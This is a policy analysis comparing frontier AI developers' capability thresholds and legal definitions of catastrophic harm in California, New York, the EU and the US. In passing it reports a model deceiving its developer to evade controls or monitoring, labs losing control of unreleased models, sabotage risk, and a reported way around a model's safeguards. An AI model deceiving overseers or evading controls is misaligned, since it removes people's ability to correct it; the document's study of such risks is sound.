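The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the top two levels and applies them to a model's abilities alone. A model that reaches High stays High however good its safeguards are, and OpenAI can release it once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. By contrast, a "medium" in an OpenAI report from 2024 may describe a dangerous model with good safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague" because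 it's unclear how much assurance would be enough.

For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that US health authorities consider most dangerous, such as smallpox. It also reaches Critical if it can produce a regulated or new biological agent without human involvement once connected to laboratory equipment.

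For cybersecurity, High means that a model removes bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. Critical means that a model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

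OpenAI uses High for abilities that make existing dangers significantly worse, and Critical for abilities that create a new kind of danger. In biology, its framework associates High with more frequent terrorist attacks using known agents, but gives no death toll. It associates Critical with a new agent that could kill millions.

A High model could therefore add more expected deaths than a Critical one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a High model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 1% to 3%. That adds 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 expected deaths a year. A Critical model that raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 0.001 percentage points adds 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 a year. Critical models still deserve stricter treatment, because a society can recover more easily from many small attacks than from one enormous one.

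### Two definitions of severe harm at one company

Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so both remain in force.

The newer document replaces High and Critical with numbered tiers. In biology, the definitions of Tier 2 and Tier 3 match those of High and Critical almost word for word. The cyber tiers also match closely, although Tier 2 adds that the model helps "small organizations". Tier 1 is for models below High.

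The definitions of harm, however, are far apart:

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Death or grave injury of thousands | More than 50 deaths |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | $1 billion of property damage or losses |
| Scope | No limit to one event | A single incident |

An attack that killed 300 people would count as severe harm under the governance framework but not under the Preparedness Framework. The financial thresholds differ by a factor of at least 100. The governance framework's lower figures closely follow California law. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may use different definitions because it is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's own evolving practices.

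"Tier 2" and "High" describe the same biological ability, but OpenAI's two documents define severe harm differently and tie that ability to death tolls that differ by a factor of at least 20. Readers therefore can't infer the size of the harm from the level. Keeping the same description isn't necessarily a mistake, because a novice who made a known pathogen might kill 60 people or 6,000.

The governance framework also states that OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its tier tables include neither estimate. If the company has these estimates, publishing even rough ranges would give readers more information than the tier does.

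### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. Anthropic doesn't use "High" or "Critical" as levels.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for "non-novel" weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and use them. OpenAI's High is similar but requires only help with creating the weapon.

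Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a much more capable group, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Today such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design and deploy a new weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist. Under OpenAI's Critical level, the expert is already present, and the test is whether the model enables that person to develop something new.

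Anthropic's framework uses COVID-19 as a reference event only for novel weapons, and describes the harm from known weapons only as "catastrophic damages". In a footnote, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It declines to adopt any statutory definition and addresses legal thresholds in separate documents.

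The plain meaning fits novel weapons better than known ones. A nerve agent released in a railway station could kill hundreds of people without destabilising any global system. If Anthropic applied the footnote strictly, help with such an attack would fall outside the policy, but the non-novel threshold seems intended to cover such attacks. A reference event for known weapons would settle whether the policy covers them.

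Anthropic's latest biological assessments focus on the threshold for novel weapons because the company already treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give the help described in the non-novel threshold. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) notes that it revised the novel-weapons threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". The February risk report used an earlier wording, so its rating may not be directly comparable with those made after the revision.

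Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so if Anthropic built a model with exactly Astra's abilities, the policy would have no equivalent of "Critical" for them. The cyber results in Anthropic's system cards therefore cannot be compared with a published threshold in the policy. Such a model could still have safeguards, since Anthropic addresses other risks through its usage policy and separate documents.

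Crossing a threshold also has less definite consequences at Anthropic than at OpenAI. For known weapons, the company plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include automated filters on conversations about weapons. For novel weapons, it plans to extend these protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them.

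Alongside these plans, the policy lists stricter recommendations for the whole industry. At the novel-weapons threshold, for instance, developers should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal the model. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations on its own. It argues that if one company paused while less careful competitors continued, the world might become less safe.

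### What a Risk Report must contain

Because Anthropic's thresholds leave so much to judgement, readers depend on the company's Risk Reports to find out how it applied them. Besides the threats, test results and safeguards, each report must explain how Anthropic chose which threats to assess, and must include four kinds of conclusion:

- the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and whether Anthropic believes a model has crossed the relevant threshold
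- the overall level of risk
- whether the benefits justify the risk, and why
- how Anthropic will monitor and reduce the risk in future

The report must also disclose notable cases where safeguards changed or differed from what the previous report described. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk already posed by competitors' models. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on that comparison, the board and the company's oversight trust must both approve the report.

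These requirements go well beyond a threshold label, particularly the comparison of risks with benefits, but they don't require a number. Although Anthropic has described Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", a report could meet every item on the list with phrases such as "very low", as the February report largely did.

Anthropic requires outside review of a report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which the company defines as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. Crossing only the novel-weapons threshold doesn't trigger this requirement. Anthropic's oversight trust can still request a review, and the company intends to make outside reviews a regular practice.

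### Google DeepMind's Critical and Tracked levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, uses "Critical" for the lowest level at which a model could cause severe harm. There is no "High" level below it. To set a Critical Capability Level, the company identifies the main routes to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels for abilities that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm.

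In biology and the other weapons categories, a model reaches the Critical level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The Tracked level covers the same actors but less harmful attacks. Cybersecurity has only a Critical level, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale.

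Google's framework comes closest of the three to describing severity in expected deaths, but its glossary doesn't define "severe" or "significant". The phrase "expected harm at severe scale" could mean that the expected harm is itself severe, or that the model makes a severe event somewhat more likely. If "severe" meant 1,000 deaths, a model that added a 1% chance of such an attack would add 10 expected deaths, and would qualify only under the second reading.

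A model that reaches either level must pass a review of the remaining risk before Google releases it. At the Critical level, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each Critical level to flag models that may reach that level before the next full assessment. If a model at a Critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to give the relevant authorities information about the model, the test results and Google's plans to reduce the risk. This resembles the confidential report to government that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but Google decides whether the risk qualifies.

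### The levels side by side

| Level | Who gets help | Baseline | Harm | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | More frequent attacks with known agents | Adds safeguards before release |
| OpenAI Critical, biology | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | None stated | A new agent that could kill millions | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
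| Anthropic non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None stated | "Catastrophic damages" | Maintains or improves current protections |
| Anthropic novel weapons | A well-funded team without a leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extends protections to more uses and advises policymakers |
| Google Tracked, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | "Significant but not severe" | Reviews remaining risk before release |
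| Google Critical, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | "Severe" | Also requires a safety case |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Not specified | None stated | More numerous and larger attacks | Adds safeguards before release and large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Nobody, or someone with only a general goal | None stated | Possible "catastrophe" | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
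| Google Critical, cyber | Not specified | No generative AI | "Severe" | Reviews remaining risk and requires a safety case |

Suppose a model can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, and an attack with that pathogen could kill thousands. OpenAI would call the model High, Google would probably call it Critical, and Anthropic would place it at its non-novel threshold. In news coverage, "Critical" for a Google model and "High" for an OpenAI model may therefore refer to the same ability.

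A Michael Dukakis Institute commentary on Astra argues that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether "Critical" matches any other developer's level. This is largely right for cyber capabilities, because Anthropic has no cyber threshold and Google's definition depends on the undefined word "severe". The published definitions do allow a rough match for biology.

The levels also take effect at different times. OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards while the company is still developing the model. For misuse, Google requires a review of safeguards only before it releases a model outside the company, although it also recommends measures to prevent theft at the Critical level.

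### How the baseline changes the label

Most of the thresholds refer to help or uplift, so the label depends on the baseline. For example, if novices with a new model score 50% on a test of planning a biological attack, and a company's threshold is double the baseline score, the model meets the threshold only if the baseline is 25% or lower. These figures are invented, including the threshold, because none of the three frameworks gives one.

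| Baseline | Score without the new model | Uplift | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 (OpenAI High) | 20% | 2.5 times | Yes |
| Current web without generative AI (Google) | 25% | 2 times | Yes |
| Best AI models of 2023 (Anthropic, novel weapons) | 30% | 1.7 times | No |
| Current web search, including AI answers | 45% | 1.1 times | No |

The model is equally capable in every row. Anthropic applies its 2023 baseline to expert teams rather than novices, but the arithmetic would work the same way.

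OpenAI's governance framework uses the first and last of these baselines in the same table. Tier 1 covers models that offer "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines, without specifying a year. Tier 2 covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. The imaginary model fits both descriptions, because much of the help that novices lacked in 2021 is now available through an ordinary search. OpenAI may intend the 2021 baseline to apply to both tiers.

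A fixed baseline catches gradual change. If each new model gives 1.2 times as much help as the one before, no release will double the help available from its predecessor, but the fourth will pass the doubling threshold when compared with the fixed baseline, because 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07.

A fixed baseline also becomes less useful with age. Once all leading models far exceed the tools of 2021, they all get the same label. The comparison gets harder to test, because evaluators can't easily give a control group the internet as it was in 2021. A fixed baseline also doesn't measure how much danger a particular release adds, which matters if attackers could use another company's model instead.

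Google DeepMind's label compares a model with a world without generative AI, but its decision to release the model may take into account whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. A model can therefore reach the Critical level and still count as an acceptable risk, partly because other models are just as dangerous. That may be reasonable for one release, but if every company reasons this way, the total risk can keep rising while each release appears to add little. A capability report should give the uplift over both a fixed baseline and the best tools currently available, so that readers can see the total increase and how much the new model adds.

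### How Astra became Critical

Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra, is the first model that OpenAI has placed at Critical in any category. The company reached that conclusion in less than a month:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's conclusion about Astra's cyber capability | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring |
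| 18 August | Astra "may" be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 1 September | Astra meets the Critical threshold | Planned to limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first |
| 3 September | Astra meets the Critical threshold | Released the model |

The first announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), followed a few days of internal tests. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before publication, based on preliminary results and expert assessments. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High. The announcement gave no test scores, so outsiders couldn't tell how close Astra was to the threshold.

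Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provided some evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included details of those flaws, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws.

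Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, it combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain complete control of it.

This is strong evidence of exceptional ability, but applying the threshold still required judgement. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the announcement describes expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's summary is also slightly weaker than the framework's definition, which requires a model to work "without human intervention". The summary says Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which could include a model that needs occasional help.

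The Critical label describes what Astra is capable of, but most customers can't get the model to do that much. OpenAI ran the ExploitBench tests with the access it gives approved defenders, not with the default settings. The released model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, therefore calls Astra both Critical and more resistant to misuse than its predecessor. Both can be true, but someone who knows only the label might expect Astra to be more dangerous than its predecessor in ordinary use.

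OpenAI's actions are harder to compare with its framework. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial pause by OpenAI, during which some Astra training and testing continued under new controls. Continuing this work was consistent with the framework if the controls met the Critical standard, but neither August announcement identifies a standard that outsiders could use to check whether they did.

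OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework because models are approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still organised its biological and cyber assessments around High and Critical.

### What "cannot rule out" does to a label

Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI's conclusion changed from "we can't show that Astra is below the threshold" to "we believe Astra is above it". Under some company practices, both conclusions would produce the same label. According to the governance framework, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

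This is a sensible rule for choosing safeguards, because a company that waited for proof might handle a dangerous model carelessly for weeks while testers finished their work. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

The label becomes less informative about how dangerous a model is, though. Suppose an ability would add 100 expected deaths a year if a model had it. One company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has the ability, and another puts the chance for its own model at 95%. Neither can rule it out, so both models get the same label, but the first adds 0.20 × 100 = 20 expected deaths a year and the second adds 95.

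The way companies test makes this uncertainty common. OpenAI first runs relatively cheap tests, and a low score can help rule out that a model has crossed the next threshold. A high score doesn't establish that it has, so OpenAI then needs slower evidence from experts and outside evaluators. Until it has that evidence, it can only say that the threshold is "not ruled out".

Models will spend more time in that position as they improve, unless tests improve as quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

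The highest label can then reflect missing evidence, as it does when software flaws are scored 10.0 for lack of details. A capability report could make this clear by adding a status to the label, such as "Critical, not ruled out" or "Critical, demonstrated", and a probability if the company has one. OpenAI's dated announcements made this distinction for Astra, but a single entry in a table of models would not show it.

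### Why the thresholds describe abilities

The companies define their thresholds by a model's abilities mainly because they can test abilities before release. They can test in a laboratory whether a model can break into a browser, but not how many deaths would result. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm, and it wants thresholds that "concretely describe" what a model might do or help someone do.

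The companies also have little history to learn from. OpenAI notes that some of the harms it wants to prevent have never happened, so safeguards may have to be in place before there is any record of damage. Google describes the science of AI risk assessment as still developing and expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic states that it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, but acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as one.

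These are good reasons to use abilities as triggers. If a model can exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, staff can act without first agreeing on how many people might die. Whether companies should also set limits on risk itself is a separate dispute.

These reasons do less to justify leaving the amount of harm undefined. Google sets its Critical levels by working backwards from severe harm to the abilities needed to cause it, and OpenAI tracks only abilities that could lead to severe harm. Both methods require some idea of how much harm is severe. OpenAI has published its figures, although they differ between its two documents. Google could do the same without changing any of its tests, and readers would then know whether "severe" starts at, say, 50 deaths or 5,000.

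## Legal definitions of catastrophic risk in deaths and dollars

California and New York both define severe harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same thresholds. The European Union mostly describes harm in words, and the US government relies on a classified test.

### California's threshold

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) covers developers of frontier models, general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

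- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The oversight condition leaves a large gap in the definition. If a criminal group directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that destroys $5 billion of property, the damage is five times the threshold, but the attack doesn't meet the cyber part of the definition because people supervised the model. A developer that reported only risks that meet the legal definition could leave out most of the uplift its model gives to human hackers.

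SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Because the comparison ignores other AI models, the baseline doesn't rise automatically when a competitor releases a stronger one. It is still hard to apply, because a novice may gain little from any single fact but a lot from a model that finds the relevant facts and explains why an attempt failed.

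### What California developers must disclose

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Most of the required content is administrative, such as a contact method, the release date and the intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

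These large developers must also publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The state decides how much harm is catastrophic, and each company decides which test results indicate a risk of that harm. This division is sensible, but the law does not require a company to show how its thresholds relate to 50 casualties, or to give a probability or a baseline. The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but SB 53 does not standardise the reporting it makes mandatory.

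Developers send some information to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Large developers send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

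A dangerous test result alone is not a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, for example when a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if it injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion, would count only if it involved such deception.

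A developer that found its model could help someone start an epidemic would therefore not have to report this within 15 days. It could wait until it released the model to summarise the finding. O'Brien and colleagues wanted reports to give defenders as much warning as possible, but SB 53 does little to provide that.

### New York's change from 100 people to 50

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages. An amendment replaced this with California's definition of catastrophic risk, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York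 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendment weakened the consequences, although the lower number makes the law look stricter. The first version banned large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, has no such ban and mainly requires companies to assess and disclose the risk. It also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

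The amendment also dropped a requirement that developers keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. This requirement was closer to STREAM's aims than anything now in either state's law.

New York requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The New York office that will run the scheme can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could adopt a common format without new legislation. Both states can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, although New York also requires a copy of each report. A single incident form could therefore eventually satisfy both states and the federal government.

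California's threshold also fell during drafting. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The findings in the final law give no reason for choosing 50.

### The European Union's incidents and risk tiers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

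- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, an incident that leads to one death counts as "serious", whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk has a casualty threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The EU act also covers "serious" harm to property but gives no figure for it.

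For harm that has not yet happened, the AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which covers large-scale effects on public health, safety and society, again without giving a number. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice must define risk tiers for dangers such as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. The tiers must be measurable, refer to a model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. A company can meet this requirement with a benchmark score, without linking the score to an amount of harm.

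The code separately requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets them do so in words. Its examples of acceptable formats include a risk score such as "moderate" or "critical" and a grid with percentages and sums in euros. A company could therefore comply fully without publishing a numerical estimate.

The model report that signatories send to the AI Office must contain much more than California's summary:

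- a description of the model, including its architecture, its capabilities and how the company developed it
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, including its safety margins and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- how the company identified, analysed and reduced the risks, with its test results
- reports from independent evaluators, or an explanation if there are none
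- any material changes in the risks since the previous report

Signatories must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. The first item goes further than the 2024 US proposal, which would have left architecture and training data out of reports. The second resembles STREAM's requirement that developers state what evidence would have changed their conclusion.

The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach but ten to report a death. Urgency can justify the difference, since an early report of a breach may help others stop an attack that is still spreading. Because the deadlines don't depend only on severity, staff couldn't work out from a severity label alone which report to send first.

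### Two invented findings

Suppose evaluators find that one model could carry out ten cyberattacks a year without human supervision, each causing $200 million of property loss and no injuries. They find that a second model could give expert-level help with a biological attack that would kill 8 people and seriously injure 60. They put the chance of that attack at 1% a year, which gives 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 expected deaths a year.

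| | California, and New York as amended | New York as first signed | EU definition of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability required | "Foreseeable and material" risk | "Unreasonable risk" | None, because the harm has already happened |
| Injuries | Serious injuries count the same as deaths | Serious injuries count the same as deaths | One serious injury is enough |
| Many small harms | Do not add up | Might add up | Each counts separately |
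| Cyber finding | Not catastrophic | Arguably critical harm | Each attack could count once it happens |
| Biological finding | Catastrophic if a 1% chance is "material" | Too few casualties | Counts once someone dies or is seriously harmed |

The biological attack exceeds California's threshold because its 8 deaths and 60 serious injuries total 68 casualties. The cyberattacks would cost $2 billion a year but don't meet the threshold, because no single attack costs more than $1 billion. A law about catastrophes can reasonably leave frequent smaller losses to other laws, but a capability report has a wider purpose and would omit these cyberattacks if it covered only catastrophes as the law defines them.

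None of the definitions sets a minimum probability, so one developer might treat a 1% annual chance as material and another might dismiss it, much as Texas jurors disagreed about whether a 1% chance of reoffending was "likely". SB 53 doesn't specify whether a smaller probability is enough when the possible toll is much larger. A 0.01% chance of killing a million people gives 100 expected deaths, over a thousand times as many as the biological finding, but a developer could still argue that the chance is too small to be material.

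The first version of the RAISE Act came closest to a test of likelihood. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer would have been responsible only if that person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Read literally, the phrase would have excluded almost every terrorist attack, since few developers would expect one to be more likely than not. Courts might have interpreted it more loosely.

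Uncertainty about the toll causes a similar problem. If evaluators expect between 10 and 500 casualties, the attack could be above or below SB 53's threshold, and the law doesn't specify whether to use the middle of the range or the upper end.

### Reporting to the US government since June 2026

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It contains no figure for deaths or dollars. The order tells agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are advanced enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

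The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the invented biological finding would not make a model "covered". The cyber finding might, but outsiders can't tell because the threshold is secret. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. This is part of what O'Brien and colleagues wanted from a coordinator, but the clearinghouse doesn't handle reports about AI capabilities.

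The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily withdraw Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from public use. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it broadly only after getting approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. It reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

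Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that it is unclear which models the framework covers. The legal advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models illustrates the problem with having no published threshold. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, calls the decision arbitrary. The withdrawal apparently followed Amazon's report of a way around a model's safeguards, rather than formal tests or an agreed definition of "too dangerous to release". Other developers could learn little from it about what would trigger the next withdrawal.

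NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* gives a more hopeful assessment of the order, arguing that a government benchmark that shows when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold could support a mandatory system later. To run such a system, the government would still need to tell companies, at least in confidence, where the threshold is and what harm it represents.

### Three bills in Congress

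By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who tests a model and how the government decides that it is too dangerous:

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What determines whether it is too dangerous |
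|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government can block it, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it if it seems unacceptably dangerous |

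The meaning of "dangerous" would depend heavily on the regulator's later decisions. The proposed SAFE AI Act would also let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Officials could enforce such a limit without estimating deaths, though choosing the limit would presumably require some idea of the harm. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

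An earlier draft shows how small changes in a definition can alter what companies must report. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the technology policy think tank FPF, found that this draft's definition of catastrophic risk didn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so the ten invented cyberattacks could have counted together. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident also didn't require actual harm, so it could have covered some near misses that state law leaves out. But the draft omitted the states' provision on models that deceive their developers.

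### Numbers in law or in a standard

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks. That approach leaves each company to choose its own capability thresholds. In September 2026, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards. It argued that companies had broken public trust and had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

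Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the organisation Fathom, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "freezing" rules in place won't work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Freedman's alternative is a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

The argument about speed is strong for capability tests. A benchmark that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may be useless next year, once every leading model gets full marks. The argument is much weaker for a threshold based on deaths, since fifty deaths will be as serious in 2036 as they are now. SB 53 makes a similar distinction: from 2027, it requires California's Department of Technology to review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but not how the law defines catastrophic risk.

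Dollar thresholds need updating for inflation. At 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years would buy what about $744 million buys now, so the threshold would gradually cover smaller harms unless legislators raised it.

It is also harder to hold verifiers accountable for rare outcomes. If a model added a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe, a verifier that wrongly approved it would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Verifiers competing for developers' business might be tempted to be lenient. A market could improve the quality of testing, but it isn't a way to decide how much risk the public should accept.

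Legislators should make that decision, because it depends on values as well as evidence. State laws already set a threshold for severity but not for probability. A legislature could add, for instance, that a developer must report a finding if the chance of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident exceeds 0.1% a year. A standards body such as NIST could then specify how to estimate that chance, which baseline to use and how to treat a wide range of possible tolls. The hypothetical biological finding, at 1% a year, would qualify. The developer could still dispute the evidence for the 1%, but could not argue that a chance that large was not "material".

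## Severity scales with a number for each level

A severity scale has several levels and can define each by an amount of harm, whereas a law like California's only separates catastrophic harm from everything below it. Governments and scientists have used such scales for decades to grade civil emergencies, nuclear accidents and asteroids, and researchers have recently built one for harm from AI.

### The UK's register of national risks

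The UK government keeps a classified assessment of the emergencies that could hit the country and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The bands below come from the *National Risk Register 2025*. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out in July 2026, but the bands probably still apply, because Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives matching figures for level 3 in the new edition.

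| Impact level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The upper limit for deaths rises about fivefold per level and the limit for cost rises tenfold, so the scale equates each death with a larger sum of money at higher levels. At the top of level 1, eight deaths rank with about £10 million, or £1.25 million per death. At the top of level 4, 1,000 deaths rank with about £10 billion, or £10 million per death. The government may not have intended to equate deaths with money, but any scale that puts both in the same row does so.

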